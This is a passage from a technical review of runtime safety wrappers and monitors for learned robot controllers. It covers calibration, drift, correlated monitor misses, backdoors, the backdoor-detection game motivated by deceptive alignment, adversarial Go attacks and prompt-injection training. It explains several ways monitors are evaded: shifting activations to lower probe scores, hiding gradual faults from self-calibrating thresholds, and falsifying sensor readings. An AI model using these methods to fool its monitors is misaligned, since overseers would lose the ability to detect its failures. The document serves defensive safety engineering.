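where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$. To find $q$, the designer takes the largest amount by which each calibration run rises above this average and applies the same rank rule to those amounts. The guarantee still covers false alarms at any time during a run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses two separate sets of runs for the calculation.

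The benefit of a time-varying threshold seems to depend on the policy. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), the type of threshold made little difference for OpenVLA, but for π0 a time-varying threshold did noticeably better than either a fixed threshold or a single calibrated one. Seligmann and colleagues use constant thresholds because some of their tasks vary greatly in length, so step 200 may be a grasp in one run and the end of another. *Tri-Info* (2026) rescales successful runs to a common length before calibrating. This aligns the recorded runs, but the final length of a run still in progress is unknown.

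For monitors that run with no natural end, statisticians use a running total that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose each check of a healthy system has at most a 5% chance of a high score, whatever happened before. The total starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 4.8 after a high score and by 0.8 after a normal one. On average the total doesn't grow, since $0.05 \times 4.8 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 1$. The chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the monitor checks. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends a monitor of this type for a robot whose successive outputs are related, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) similarly limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole period. However, the condition "whatever happened before" is hard to meet. It fails,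 for example, if a shadow on the table raises the score for ten frames in a row.

Some published guarantees cover much less than a designer might assume. *SentryVLA* (2026) states that its guarantee applies to one movement sampled from the policy. The guarantee does not cover the movement the system finally selects or a whole run.

### When conditions change

All of these methods assume that the robot's operating conditions stay the same as in the calibration runs. In *RESCUE*'s tests, a monitor modelled on *SAFE* had a target of 5% false alarms but produced 26.5%. Its scores still separated failures from successes well, so its AUROC would not have revealed the problem. A worn joint or a drifting sensor could cause a similar shift even if the robot's task stayed the same.

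One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added distracting objects and reworded instructions, ran the policy again, and used the new runs for training and calibration. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. On a real robot running π0, wider calibration raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, and wider training raised it to 0.58. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. The three measured scores, however, are averages over calibration settings from 10% to 90%, including some that nobody would choose for a robot. Wider calibration restores the guarantee only if the mixture of runs matches what the robot meets in use.

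Another remedy is to let the threshold adjust itself. The usual rule is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.02$, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.019 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.001. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate has to approach 5%, even if conditions change.

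The alarm rate approaches 5% even if the system is broken, as *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) points out. Suppose a fault permanently adds 1 to every score. The rule produces about $1/0.02 = 50$ extra alarms, after which the threshold has risen by 1 and alarms return to their normal rate. If the fault instead grows by 0.0002 per step, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 6% and stays there however large the fault becomes. An operator watching only the alarm rate would see almost nothing wrong.

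Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to any monitor that must tolerate gradual drift. If harmless drift can move the scores by up to $v$ per step in either direction, a fault that moves them by $2v$ per step can go unnoticed. When the fault raises the scores by $2v$ per step and drift lowers them by $v$, the net change is $v$ per step, which looks exactly like harmless drift. A designer can limit the damage by capping how far the threshold may move before a person has to inspect the robot. Huriot and colleagues' filter uses a similar rule but adjusts in a safer direction, because errors make it more cautious.

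### Monitors that miss the same failures

Since every monitor misses some failures, a designer may want to use two. If each misses 5% of failures and the misses are independent, both miss only $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. But a *common-cause failure*, one fault that defeats several protective layers at once, can make this estimate far too low.

Suppose that in 0.5% of failures a shared cause, such as glare on the camera, makes both monitors miss. For each still to miss 5% overall, its miss rate in the remaining cases has to be $(0.05 - 0.005)/0.995 \approx 4.5\%$. If those misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

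$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.045^2 \approx 0.7\%.$$

That is almost three times the figure for independent monitors, although the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each monitor's misses. A third monitor with the same weakness would reduce the rate to about 0.51%, and adding more like it could not bring the rate below 0.5%.

Real monitors can miss many of the same failures. *ReAP* (2026) pairs a failure detector with a risk predictor. Of 75 failed OpenVLA runs, 41 triggered both monitors, 21 triggered only one and 13 triggered neither. Independent monitors with the same total number of alarms would have jointly missed at most about 7. Of 60 failed π0 runs, both monitors missed 9, compared with at most 4 under independence. In both cases, the pair missed about twice as many failures as independence would predict, probably because some failures are hard for both to detect. These counts come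 from a single repetition of the experiment.

A probe inside the controller is especially likely to fail when the controller does. It reads activations that the network computed from the same camera image as the command, so a dirty lens affects both the command and the alarm. If the network computes the same activations for a glass door as for an open doorway, no probe on those activations can distinguish them, and the robot drives into the door without an alarm. An ultrasonic sensor with its own simple stopping rule would detect the glass, though a power failure could still disable both the sensor and the probe. Two monitors with separate sensors can also share a weakness if their builders calibrated them on the same recordings, because a change in conditions then makes both thresholds wrong.

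### Any alarm, all alarms or a graded response

The simplest rules for combining two monitors are to act when either raises an alarm or to act only when both do. *ReAP* reports results for both rules.

| Policy and rule | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, either monitor | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| OpenVLA, both monitors | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| π0, either monitor | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
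| π0, both monitors | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

For π0, acting when either alarm fires looks clearly better, because it caught 13 more failures and added two false alarms. For OpenVLA, the better choice depends on how often the policy fails in use. Half of these runs failed, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, acting on either alarm would catch about 3 more failures in 10,000 runs and interrupt about 2,000 more runs that would have succeeded.

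Other researchers disagree about whether a wrapper should respond when either monitor raises an alarm or only when both do. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a monitor of the robot's observations with one of its movements. Responding to either predicted every failure but very often raised false alarms, so the paper requires both, which still caught 91% of failures. Seligmann and colleagues respond to either. Requiring both also delays the response, because the wrapper has to wait for the slower monitor. It would be a mistake for monitors designed to detect different failures, since a failure that only one of them detected would not trigger a response.

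A designer who acts on either of two alarms can keep the total false alarm rate at or below 5% by calibrating each monitor to 2.5%. This works however closely the monitors are related, but it makes each one less sensitive. Calibrating the combined alarm directly leaves less of the 5% unused. *Tri-Info* averages the outputs of three separately trained detectors and calibrates the result, but averaging can hide a strong warning. If one detector gives a failure probability of 0.9 and the other two give 0.1, the average is about 0.37.

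In a *graded response*, the wrapper interferes more when the evidence is stronger. It might slow the robot when either monitor raises an alarm and stop it when both do. With the OpenVLA counts above, the robot would have stopped in 41 failed runs and at least slowed down in 21 more, while only 6 successful runs would have ended in a needless stop. Slowing down also gives the monitors more time. If harm is 1 second away, halving the speed leaves about 2 seconds, which may be enough for a second monitor to confirm the alarm. However, a slowed robot reaches each part of its task later than the calibration runs did, so a threshold that varies over time no longer matches the robot's progress. The calibration set should therefore include slowed runs.

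Zhong and colleagues give learned risk scores even less authority and never let them override the fixed checks. Their results support this caution, since the full system still failed to predict 14% of collisions.

Some evidence supports using different detectors for different kinds of failure. Agia does this in Sentinel, with separate monitors for erratic movement and lack of progress. Seligmann and colleagues combine a detector of unusual activations with a detector of inconsistent movement plans. The activation detector often gave the earlier warning and worked better when the robot kept repeating a failed action, while the plan detector worked better when the robot moved jerkily.

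The detector for inconsistent plans was sometimes more accurate alone than in combination. Averaged over the simulated tasks with π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for inconsistent plans alone and 0.72 for the combination. With another policy, X-VLA, the figures were 0.96 and 0.94, but the combination gave earlier warnings. The combination's main advantage is that a designer does not have to know in advance which detector will suit a task. Together, the two detectors added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

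Both can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest catching these with a vision-language model, as Sentinel does. Such a model helps only if it can finish before it is too late for an alarm to be useful. Seligmann and colleagues also say that their detectors alone are not enough for a robot working around people.

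## Adversarial inputs, hidden triggers and controllers that exploit the wrapper

Designers measure a monitor's miss rate on failures that nobody has selected. An attacker who can choose which failure to cause can choose one that the monitor misses, so a measured miss rate of 1% is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. Similarly, a filter's model of the plant may be wrong in only a few states, but those errors matter much more if something steers the plant into them.

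### Four sources of adversarial structure

A *crafted input* is a change to what the sensors receive, such as a pattern on a wall, that someone has chosen to make the network err. It can also cause errors in anything else that relies on the same camera, including a learned obstacle detector and any probe on the network's activations. An attacker who knows how a monitor works may be able to find inputs that cause a failure while the monitor's score stays normal.

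*Hostile agents* are people, vehicles or robots that act to make the controller fail, which they can do without touching its sensors. They can violate the plant model's assumptions as well as cause errors in the network, because a filter for a shared space has to assume limits on what others will do. Bak and Tran's proof for the ACAS Xu networks assumed an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, so it does not cover a pilot who steers towards the drone.

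A *backdoor* is a change to the network that makes it behave differently on a particular input, the *trigger*, and normally almost everywhere else. Someone with access to the training data or the weights can plant one. It threatens the network and every monitor calibrated on ordinary runs, because those runs don't contain the trigger. A verifier's proof holds for every input in the region it covers, including triggers, but a trigger in a camera image will usually lie outside any region that verifiers can handle.

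*Training pressure* can undermine the monitor even without an attacker. If training rewards the controller for not triggering the monitor, the controller may learn to fail in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

### A controller that drives to the edge

A filter that relies only on the plant withstands all of these threats insofar as they act through the network, because its proof covers every command and a network with a backdoor can only send commands. The filter does not have to detect the backdoor or recognise the trigger. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying such a wrapper does not become harder as the controller grows more complex.

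The network still influences which states the plant visits, and this can expose errors in the model. Take the vehicle driving towards a wall. A filter that assumes a braking rate of 1 allows a speed of 4 at a distance of 8. If the brakes deliver only 0.8, full braking over that distance lowers $v^2$ from 16 to $16 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 8 = 3.2$, and the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of about 1.8. In general, a vehicle that starts braking at the edge of the assumed safe set, at distance $d$, with real braking $b$, hits the wall at

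$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2d(1-b)}.$$

Impact speed grows with the square root of the braking shortfall, so even small errors matter. At a distance of 8, brakes that fall short by 1% lead to an impact at a speed of 0.4, and a 5% shortfall leads to one at 0.9. A cautious controller that approaches at a speed of 3 would stop in time even if the brakes delivered only 0.6. Thousands of runs with the cautious controller could therefore fail to reveal that the filter's model is wrong, while a controller that always drives to the limit the filter allows would reveal it in the first run.

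Training can produce such a controller without anyone intending it. If a network is rewarded for reaching its target quickly and the filter is active during training, requesting full acceleration all the time doesn't reduce its reward, because the filter does the braking. The filter, meant for rare emergencies, then determines the vehicle's speed on every approach. Engineers should therefore test a wrapper with a controller that always requests the worst command, even if the network they plan to use behaves well. Computing the safe set for the weakest expected braking gives further protection.

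The guarantee also covers only the rules in the constraint set. A robot arm could stay within every joint limit and still pour hot tea on someone if no rule prohibits it. The network may also be able to affect the wrapper through something other than its motor commands. For example, if it aims the camera that the filter uses to find obstacles, it can turn the camera away from an obstacle.

### False readings and forced stops

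Someone who can falsify the wrapper's measurements doesn't need to influence the network. Suppose the measured distance to the wall is always 2 units too large. At a true distance of 8, the filter receives a reading of 10 and allows a speed of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Even with perfect brakes, the vehicle then hits the wall at a speed of 2.

A filter that allows for measurement error, like that of Brunke and colleagues, tolerates any error within its assumed bound, including a deliberate one. But designers base this bound on ordinary sensor noise, and an attacker can exceed it. A consistency check helps against crude attacks. If the vehicle moves at 3 and the wrapper checks the distance every 0.1 time units, successive readings should fall by about 0.3, so a sudden jump of 2 would stand out. An error that grows by 0.02 per check would probably pass as noise, yet it reaches 2 after 100 checks.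 Atarmla's result on gradual drift describes the same limit for monitors. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle protects better, because the attacker then has to falsify both readings consistently.

False readings can also trigger an unnecessary fallback. If the measured distance is 2 units too small, the filter receives 6 instead of 8 and brakes a vehicle travelling at 3.8, even though the vehicle could still stop within the true distance. This braking is a nuisance on an empty road and dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. An attacker may not need to tamper with a sensor, since anyone can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it.

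The harm an attacker can do by triggering the fallback depends on what the fallback does. For the humanoid robot that Sun and colleagues studied, stopping was most dangerous while it was picking up or placing an object, so an attacker would force a stop at one of those moments. Forced stops also give operators a reason to switch the wrapper off.

A signal that outsiders can easily influence should trigger only a mild response, such as slowing down, until an independent sensor confirms it. Waiting for confirmation is acceptable only if the robot would still have time to stop afterward.

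### The backdoor-detection game

Could a monitor with complete access to a controller's weights recognise a backdoor trigger when it arrives? *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this question into a game. Both players know a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as a controller that only decides whether to brake.

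1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a clean function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger.
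5. The defender examines the function and the input, and accepts or rejects. The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is *defendable* with a given confidence if some detection method lets the defender win at least that often against every attacker.

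The trigger $x^*$ must be random, and the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing it. Consider functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see $x^*$ first, it could choose the function that outputs 1 on $x^*$ as the clean function and one that outputs 1 on some other random input as the backdoored function. In both cases the defender would receive a random function of this kind and a random input on which it outputs 0, so no method could tell the cases apart, even though the functions are very simple. If the attacker has to choose $f$ first, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on $x^*$. The backdoored function then has to output 1 on $x^*$, and the defender can reject any input on which the function it receives outputs 1.

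### When detection is possible

With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible assignment of zeros and ones. A class that can only draw a cut-off on a line, with 0 below it and 1 above, has VC dimension 1, because no such function gives 1 at a lower point and 0 at a higher one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

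$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Detection is reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

In their detection method, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, fits a new function to the results, and uses it to predict the output on the input in question. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, the chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on any of them is at most about one in five, so the new function usually learns only the clean behaviour. The defender repeats this many times and rejects if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output. For a VC dimension of 10 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each repetition uses about 200,000 inputs, and their proof gives a failure probability of about 0.015%.

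This method can take exponential time. For a defender with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove three further results.

- *Learnable classes.* If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, an efficient defence exists. The converse is false, since they construct a class that is easier to defend than to learn.
- *Polynomial-size circuits.* These are all computations built from a manageable number of logic gates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of an efficient way to scramble a program so that nobody can recover how it works, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing.
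- *Decision trees.* When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect the trigger in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once.

The defence for decision trees relies on how the tree computes its output. A tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf at depth $k$ fixes $k$ bits, so a random input reaches it with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf below depth 20 with probability at most $1000 \times 2^{-21}$, or about 0.05%.

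Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the clean tree and at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that matches both leaves, and at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs do. So

$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-42}$, then $a + b$ is at least 42. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the clean tree, so $a$ is almost certainly 20 or less, in which case $b$ is at least 22. The defender only has to reject any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 20. This rule wrongly rejects at most 0.05% of clean inputs and misses at most 0.05% of triggers.

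### What the theorems imply for trained networks

A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the product in the theorem is about 1,000, so the best guaranteed confidence is no better than chance. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor that affects one in a hundred million is too common for that guarantee and too rare for any ordinary amount of testing to find. These are worst cases over all networks of that size, and a particular network could be much easier to defend.

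Large networks can carry out the same computations as circuits, so the result on circuits rules out an efficient detector that works for every possible network. It does not show that ordinary training produces networks on which detection fails. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, because people already struggle to work out how networks compute.

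Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like the one for trees, it exploits the way the function computes its output. An activation monitor works in a similar way, but a simple version could fail. They give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each gate separately for unusual combinations would miss the trigger. The early activation monitors that looked for unfamiliar patterns compared many units at once, which is harder to evade, but the example shows that rare behaviour can arise from steps that are each common. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, but nobody knows how to do the same for a large network.

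They study backdoors mainly because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. Here no attacker has to cope with a random trigger, because the behaviour would arise from the network's structure and its training data. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process produced the problem. But the developers have the training data and the full training history, which the defender in the game lacks. It is an open question whether this extra information makes detection feasible. They also leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits. If it does, shallow circuits would be a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn.

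Detecting a trigger when it arrives is easier than finding it by inspecting the network beforehand. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldwasser and others showing that, for certain simple networks, no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that a certain statistical problem is hard. An operator who downloads a network therefore can't rely on scanning its weights to find a backdoor.

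Defenders are in a better position if the attacker can only alter the labels of training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure which installs a hidden rule from labelled examples has learned that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, a rule based on one secret position was easy to install and to recover, while attempts to install or recover a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem did no better than chance.

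However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko says that access to the weights does not supply them. On a robot, each observed trigger could cause an accident. The result also does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights.

Published defences may look better than they are. *SoK* (2025) reviews 183 of them and finds that researchers almost never test them against attackers who know the defence. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of tiny images. Success on handwritten digits is little evidence that a defence will work on images from a robot's cameras. It therefore seems wiser to limit what any command can make the robot do than to rely on finding the trigger.

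### Lessons from Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether developers can make a network robust against hostile agents. The rules are simple and can be programmed exactly, and the best programs play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, uses a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to look ahead. Its search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

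*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs. It usually wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which amateurs can easily learn to anticipate.

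Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first, already part of KataGo's official training, was to start some games from hand-written positions showing the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program, which could query the program's network but had no access to its weights.

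The table shows how often the attackers won. The figure of 27% comes from the study's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
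| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

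All three defences failed against newly trained attackers, most of which used another version of the same ring attack. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat, and the attacker from the last round needed 26%.

Defending against a known attack was much easier. The original attacker never won against the program trained on hand-written positions, although only a few in every thousand training games started from those positions. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat every attacker from earlier rounds. A designer who tested only with old attacks would have concluded that the defences worked. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

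The result is relevant to wrappers that use learned safety filters. KataGo's search resembles a wrapper that simulates the plant before accepting a command, and its model of the game is perfect. It still loses because the search ends in positions that a network has to evaluate, and the network misjudges large rings. The filter that kept Skittles in their bag also uses a learned value to judge states, so a hostile agent could look for states that it wrongly rates as safe. Black-box Simplex, by contrast, requires each simulated plan to end in a state that engineers have proved safe, so a misleading evaluation can't get an unsafe plan accepted.

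A robot would be harder to attack in one respect, because someone facing a delivery robot in the street gets few attempts, whereas the Go attackers played an enormous number of games against a frozen copy of the program. But an attacker who can obtain the robot's policy can practise in simulation.

Later work has not settled whether a different network architecture would help against ring attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, measured on 24 games from the original attack. The defences in Tseng and colleagues' study also did well against old attacks, so this result may not hold against new ones. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. Its developers report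 stronger networks but no test against ring attacks, and the 78% in the table is a good reason to run one.

Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, using prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model reads. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily during training, and training against several defenders made the attacks more diverse. This suggests that such training can also protect against attacks not seen in training. However, a fixed set of separate tests is easier to pass than a new attacker trained against the finished model, and it was this kind of attacker that defeated the Go programs.

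### Adding noise to the input

*Randomised smoothing* gives a network a guarantee against small changes to its input. Instead of running it once, the wrapper runs it on many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. For a monitor that answers "clear" or "obstacle", let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. No change to the image smaller than

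$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

With colour values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 0.58. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 8.7, fifteen times the radius that the guarantee covers. Smoothing therefore protects against faint patterns spread over the image, but not against most objects that someone could place in front of a camera. It also takes time, because the wrapper needs about 300 noisy copies to be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, even if all of them give the same answer.

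The guarantee also holds when the network's answer is wrong. If the network mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, smoothing makes that mistake more stable. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, because an attacker needs only one route that the defence does not cover.

A related method can remove some backdoors without detecting them. According to Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can turn a backdoored model into a clean one if the model satisfies a smoothness assumption. This would avoid the difficulty of scanning weights. Choudhary and colleagues also recommend work on removing backdoors this way. Someone would have to show that the assumption holds for a robot controller, and a policy that has to brake sharply at a certain distance may not be smooth there.

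### Secret and varied monitors

A designer can try to keep a monitor secret so that attackers can't exploit knowledge of it. This makes an attack harder, but the Go attackers succeeded without seeing any weights. A monitor's reactions also reveal information, since anyone can see a robot slow down. The detection game's positive results hold without secrecy, because the attacker is assumed to know the method. Secrecy is a useful extra obstacle, provided that the safety case doesn't depend on it.

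A wrapper can also choose at random among several monitors. Suppose there are five, and an attack evades exactly one of them. A single attempt then succeeds one time in five. If the attacker can try ten times without consequences, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Random selection therefore works best when a detected attempt has consequences, such as stopping the robot until a person has investigated.

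This calculation also assumes that one attack does not evade several monitors. In Go, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits without further training, and an adapted version won most games. Two programs with different architectures had much the same weakness, perhaps because both learned by playing against themselves. Running monitors side by side, with different sensors and training data, would probably protect better than rotating among similar ones.

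### Keeping monitor signals out of training

Designers can train a controller with a penalty for each alarm from a good monitor, but whether this is wise depends on what the monitor measures. Phan and colleagues penalised commands that would have triggered the Simplex switch. That switch used the distance to obstacles, so their rover could avoid the penalty only by staying away from them.

A probe on the activations is different, because the network can change its activations without changing what the robot does. Suppose the probe's score is $w^\top z + b$ and the next layer begins by computing $Wz + c$. If training shifts every activation vector $z$ by $-kw/\|w\|^2$, the score falls by $k$. If training also adds $kWw/\|w\|^2$ to $c$, the next layer computes the same values as before. The robot then fails just as often, with fewer alarms. Recalibrating would correct this uniform shift, because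 the threshold would fall along with the scores, but it wouldn't help if the shift occurred only in runs that fail. The penalty could still teach the network to fail less often, but a falling alarm rate doesn't show whether the robot is failing less or the probe is missing more failures.

A team can create the same pressure without putting the monitor in the reward if it selects policies that trigger fewer alarms. Suppose policy A fails in 4% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of its failures, while policy B fails in 6% and the monitor catches only half. The monitor then raises true alarms in 3.6% of A's runs and 3% of B's. If false alarm rates are equal, the team picks B, even though B fails more often and the monitor misses a larger share of its failures.

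Using the monitor to clean training data has a similar effect. If 100 of 1,000 recorded runs are failures and the monitor removes 90 of them, the remaining 10 are all ones it cannot detect. Those are then the only failures that a policy trained to imitate the remaining runs can copy. Cleaning may still be worthwhile because it removes most of the bad examples, but the monitor's old miss rate no longer applies afterwards.

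The controller can't learn from the warnings of a monitor that is kept out of training. A reasonable compromise is to train on signals about the plant, such as distances, contact forces and human-labelled failures, and to reserve at least one activation monitor that never influences the reward, the choice of policy or the training data. After every round of training, engineers should remeasure the reserved monitor's miss rate on failures that they identified without its help. If they respond to a poor result by retraining the controller until the monitor catches more failures, they are selecting policies by the monitor's output and need another monitor that has played no part in training or policy selection.

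## Gathering evidence that the wrapped system is safe enough

Designers usually have to convince someone outside their team, such as a regulator, that a wrapped system is safe enough to use. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation applies strict safety requirements to any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) flight hours. No test programme can measure such a low rate directly, so designers have to divide the safety argument into claims they can check separately.

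### Dividing the safety argument

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The safe set is right for this plant | A proof from the plant model, plus measurements showing that the real plant stays within the model's error bounds |
| The fallback works wherever it may have to take over | A proof for a simple manoeuvre, or trials from many starting states for a learned one |
| The intervention code follows the design | Code review, formal verification, and measurements of the longest running time on the actual computer |
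| The monitors catch enough failures early enough | Miss rates and delays on failed runs that nobody used to build or calibrate them |
| The operating conditions match the assumptions | Records of real use, checks during operation, and limits on where operators may use the system |
| The parts work together | Tests of the complete system, including tests with deliberate faults |

After retraining the network, engineers have to recheck the activation monitors, any proofs about the network's outputs, and the accuracy of the plant model in states that the system rarely reached under the old network.

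Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which establishes whether a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which establishes whether it meets its users' needs. A proof is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the designers forgot a rule, such as one against pouring hot tea on people. To find missing rules, an assessor needs accident records and people who know the task. A better proof or a better understanding of the network would not replace them.

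### Testing the parts together

Components that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. In the earlier example of a vehicle driving towards a wall with perfect brakes, suppose one team builds a sensor that measures distance exactly but delivers each reading 0.3 time units late. Another team proves that the filter is safe, assuming that the readings are current. At a speed of 4, the filter starts full braking when the reading is 8. By then the wall is 6.8 away, and the vehicle hits it at a speed of about 1.5. The sensor is accurate and the proof is correct, but the two teams made different assumptions about time.

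A test of the complete vehicle would find this error if it included an approach at the highest permitted speed. Ordinary driving might not include one, and it will rarely include a broken sensor or an overloaded processor. Engineers therefore use *fault injection*, which means causing faults on purpose and checking whether the system stays safe. For this vehicle, they could freeze the distance reading at a plausible value, delay the filter's decision, weaken the brakes, or replace the network with a program that always requests full acceleration. They should also inject a fault while the fallback is already in control.

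The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Twenty kinds of fault form 190 pairs, and injecting each pair at 50 different moments of a task takes 9,500 runs. That is feasible in simulation but usually not on hardware, so engineers have to choose which cases to repeat on the real machine. Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but estimating how often the fault will occur requires other evidence, such as maintenance records. Fault injection also cannot reveal the effect of a fault that nobody thought to inject.

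### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $N$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

To bring the bound down to one failure per billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one vehicle about 340,000 years of continuous operation, or a fleet of 1,000 about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about $4.7/N$, and the fleet would then need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

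The same formula applies to trials. Auto GCAS made 1,670 recoveries in testing without a failure, which gives an upper bound of about one failure in 560 recoveries. This is an excellent record for a flight test programme, but the number of recoveries alone cannot establish a much lower failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A software update during testing restarts the count unless engineers can show that the update doesn't affect safety.

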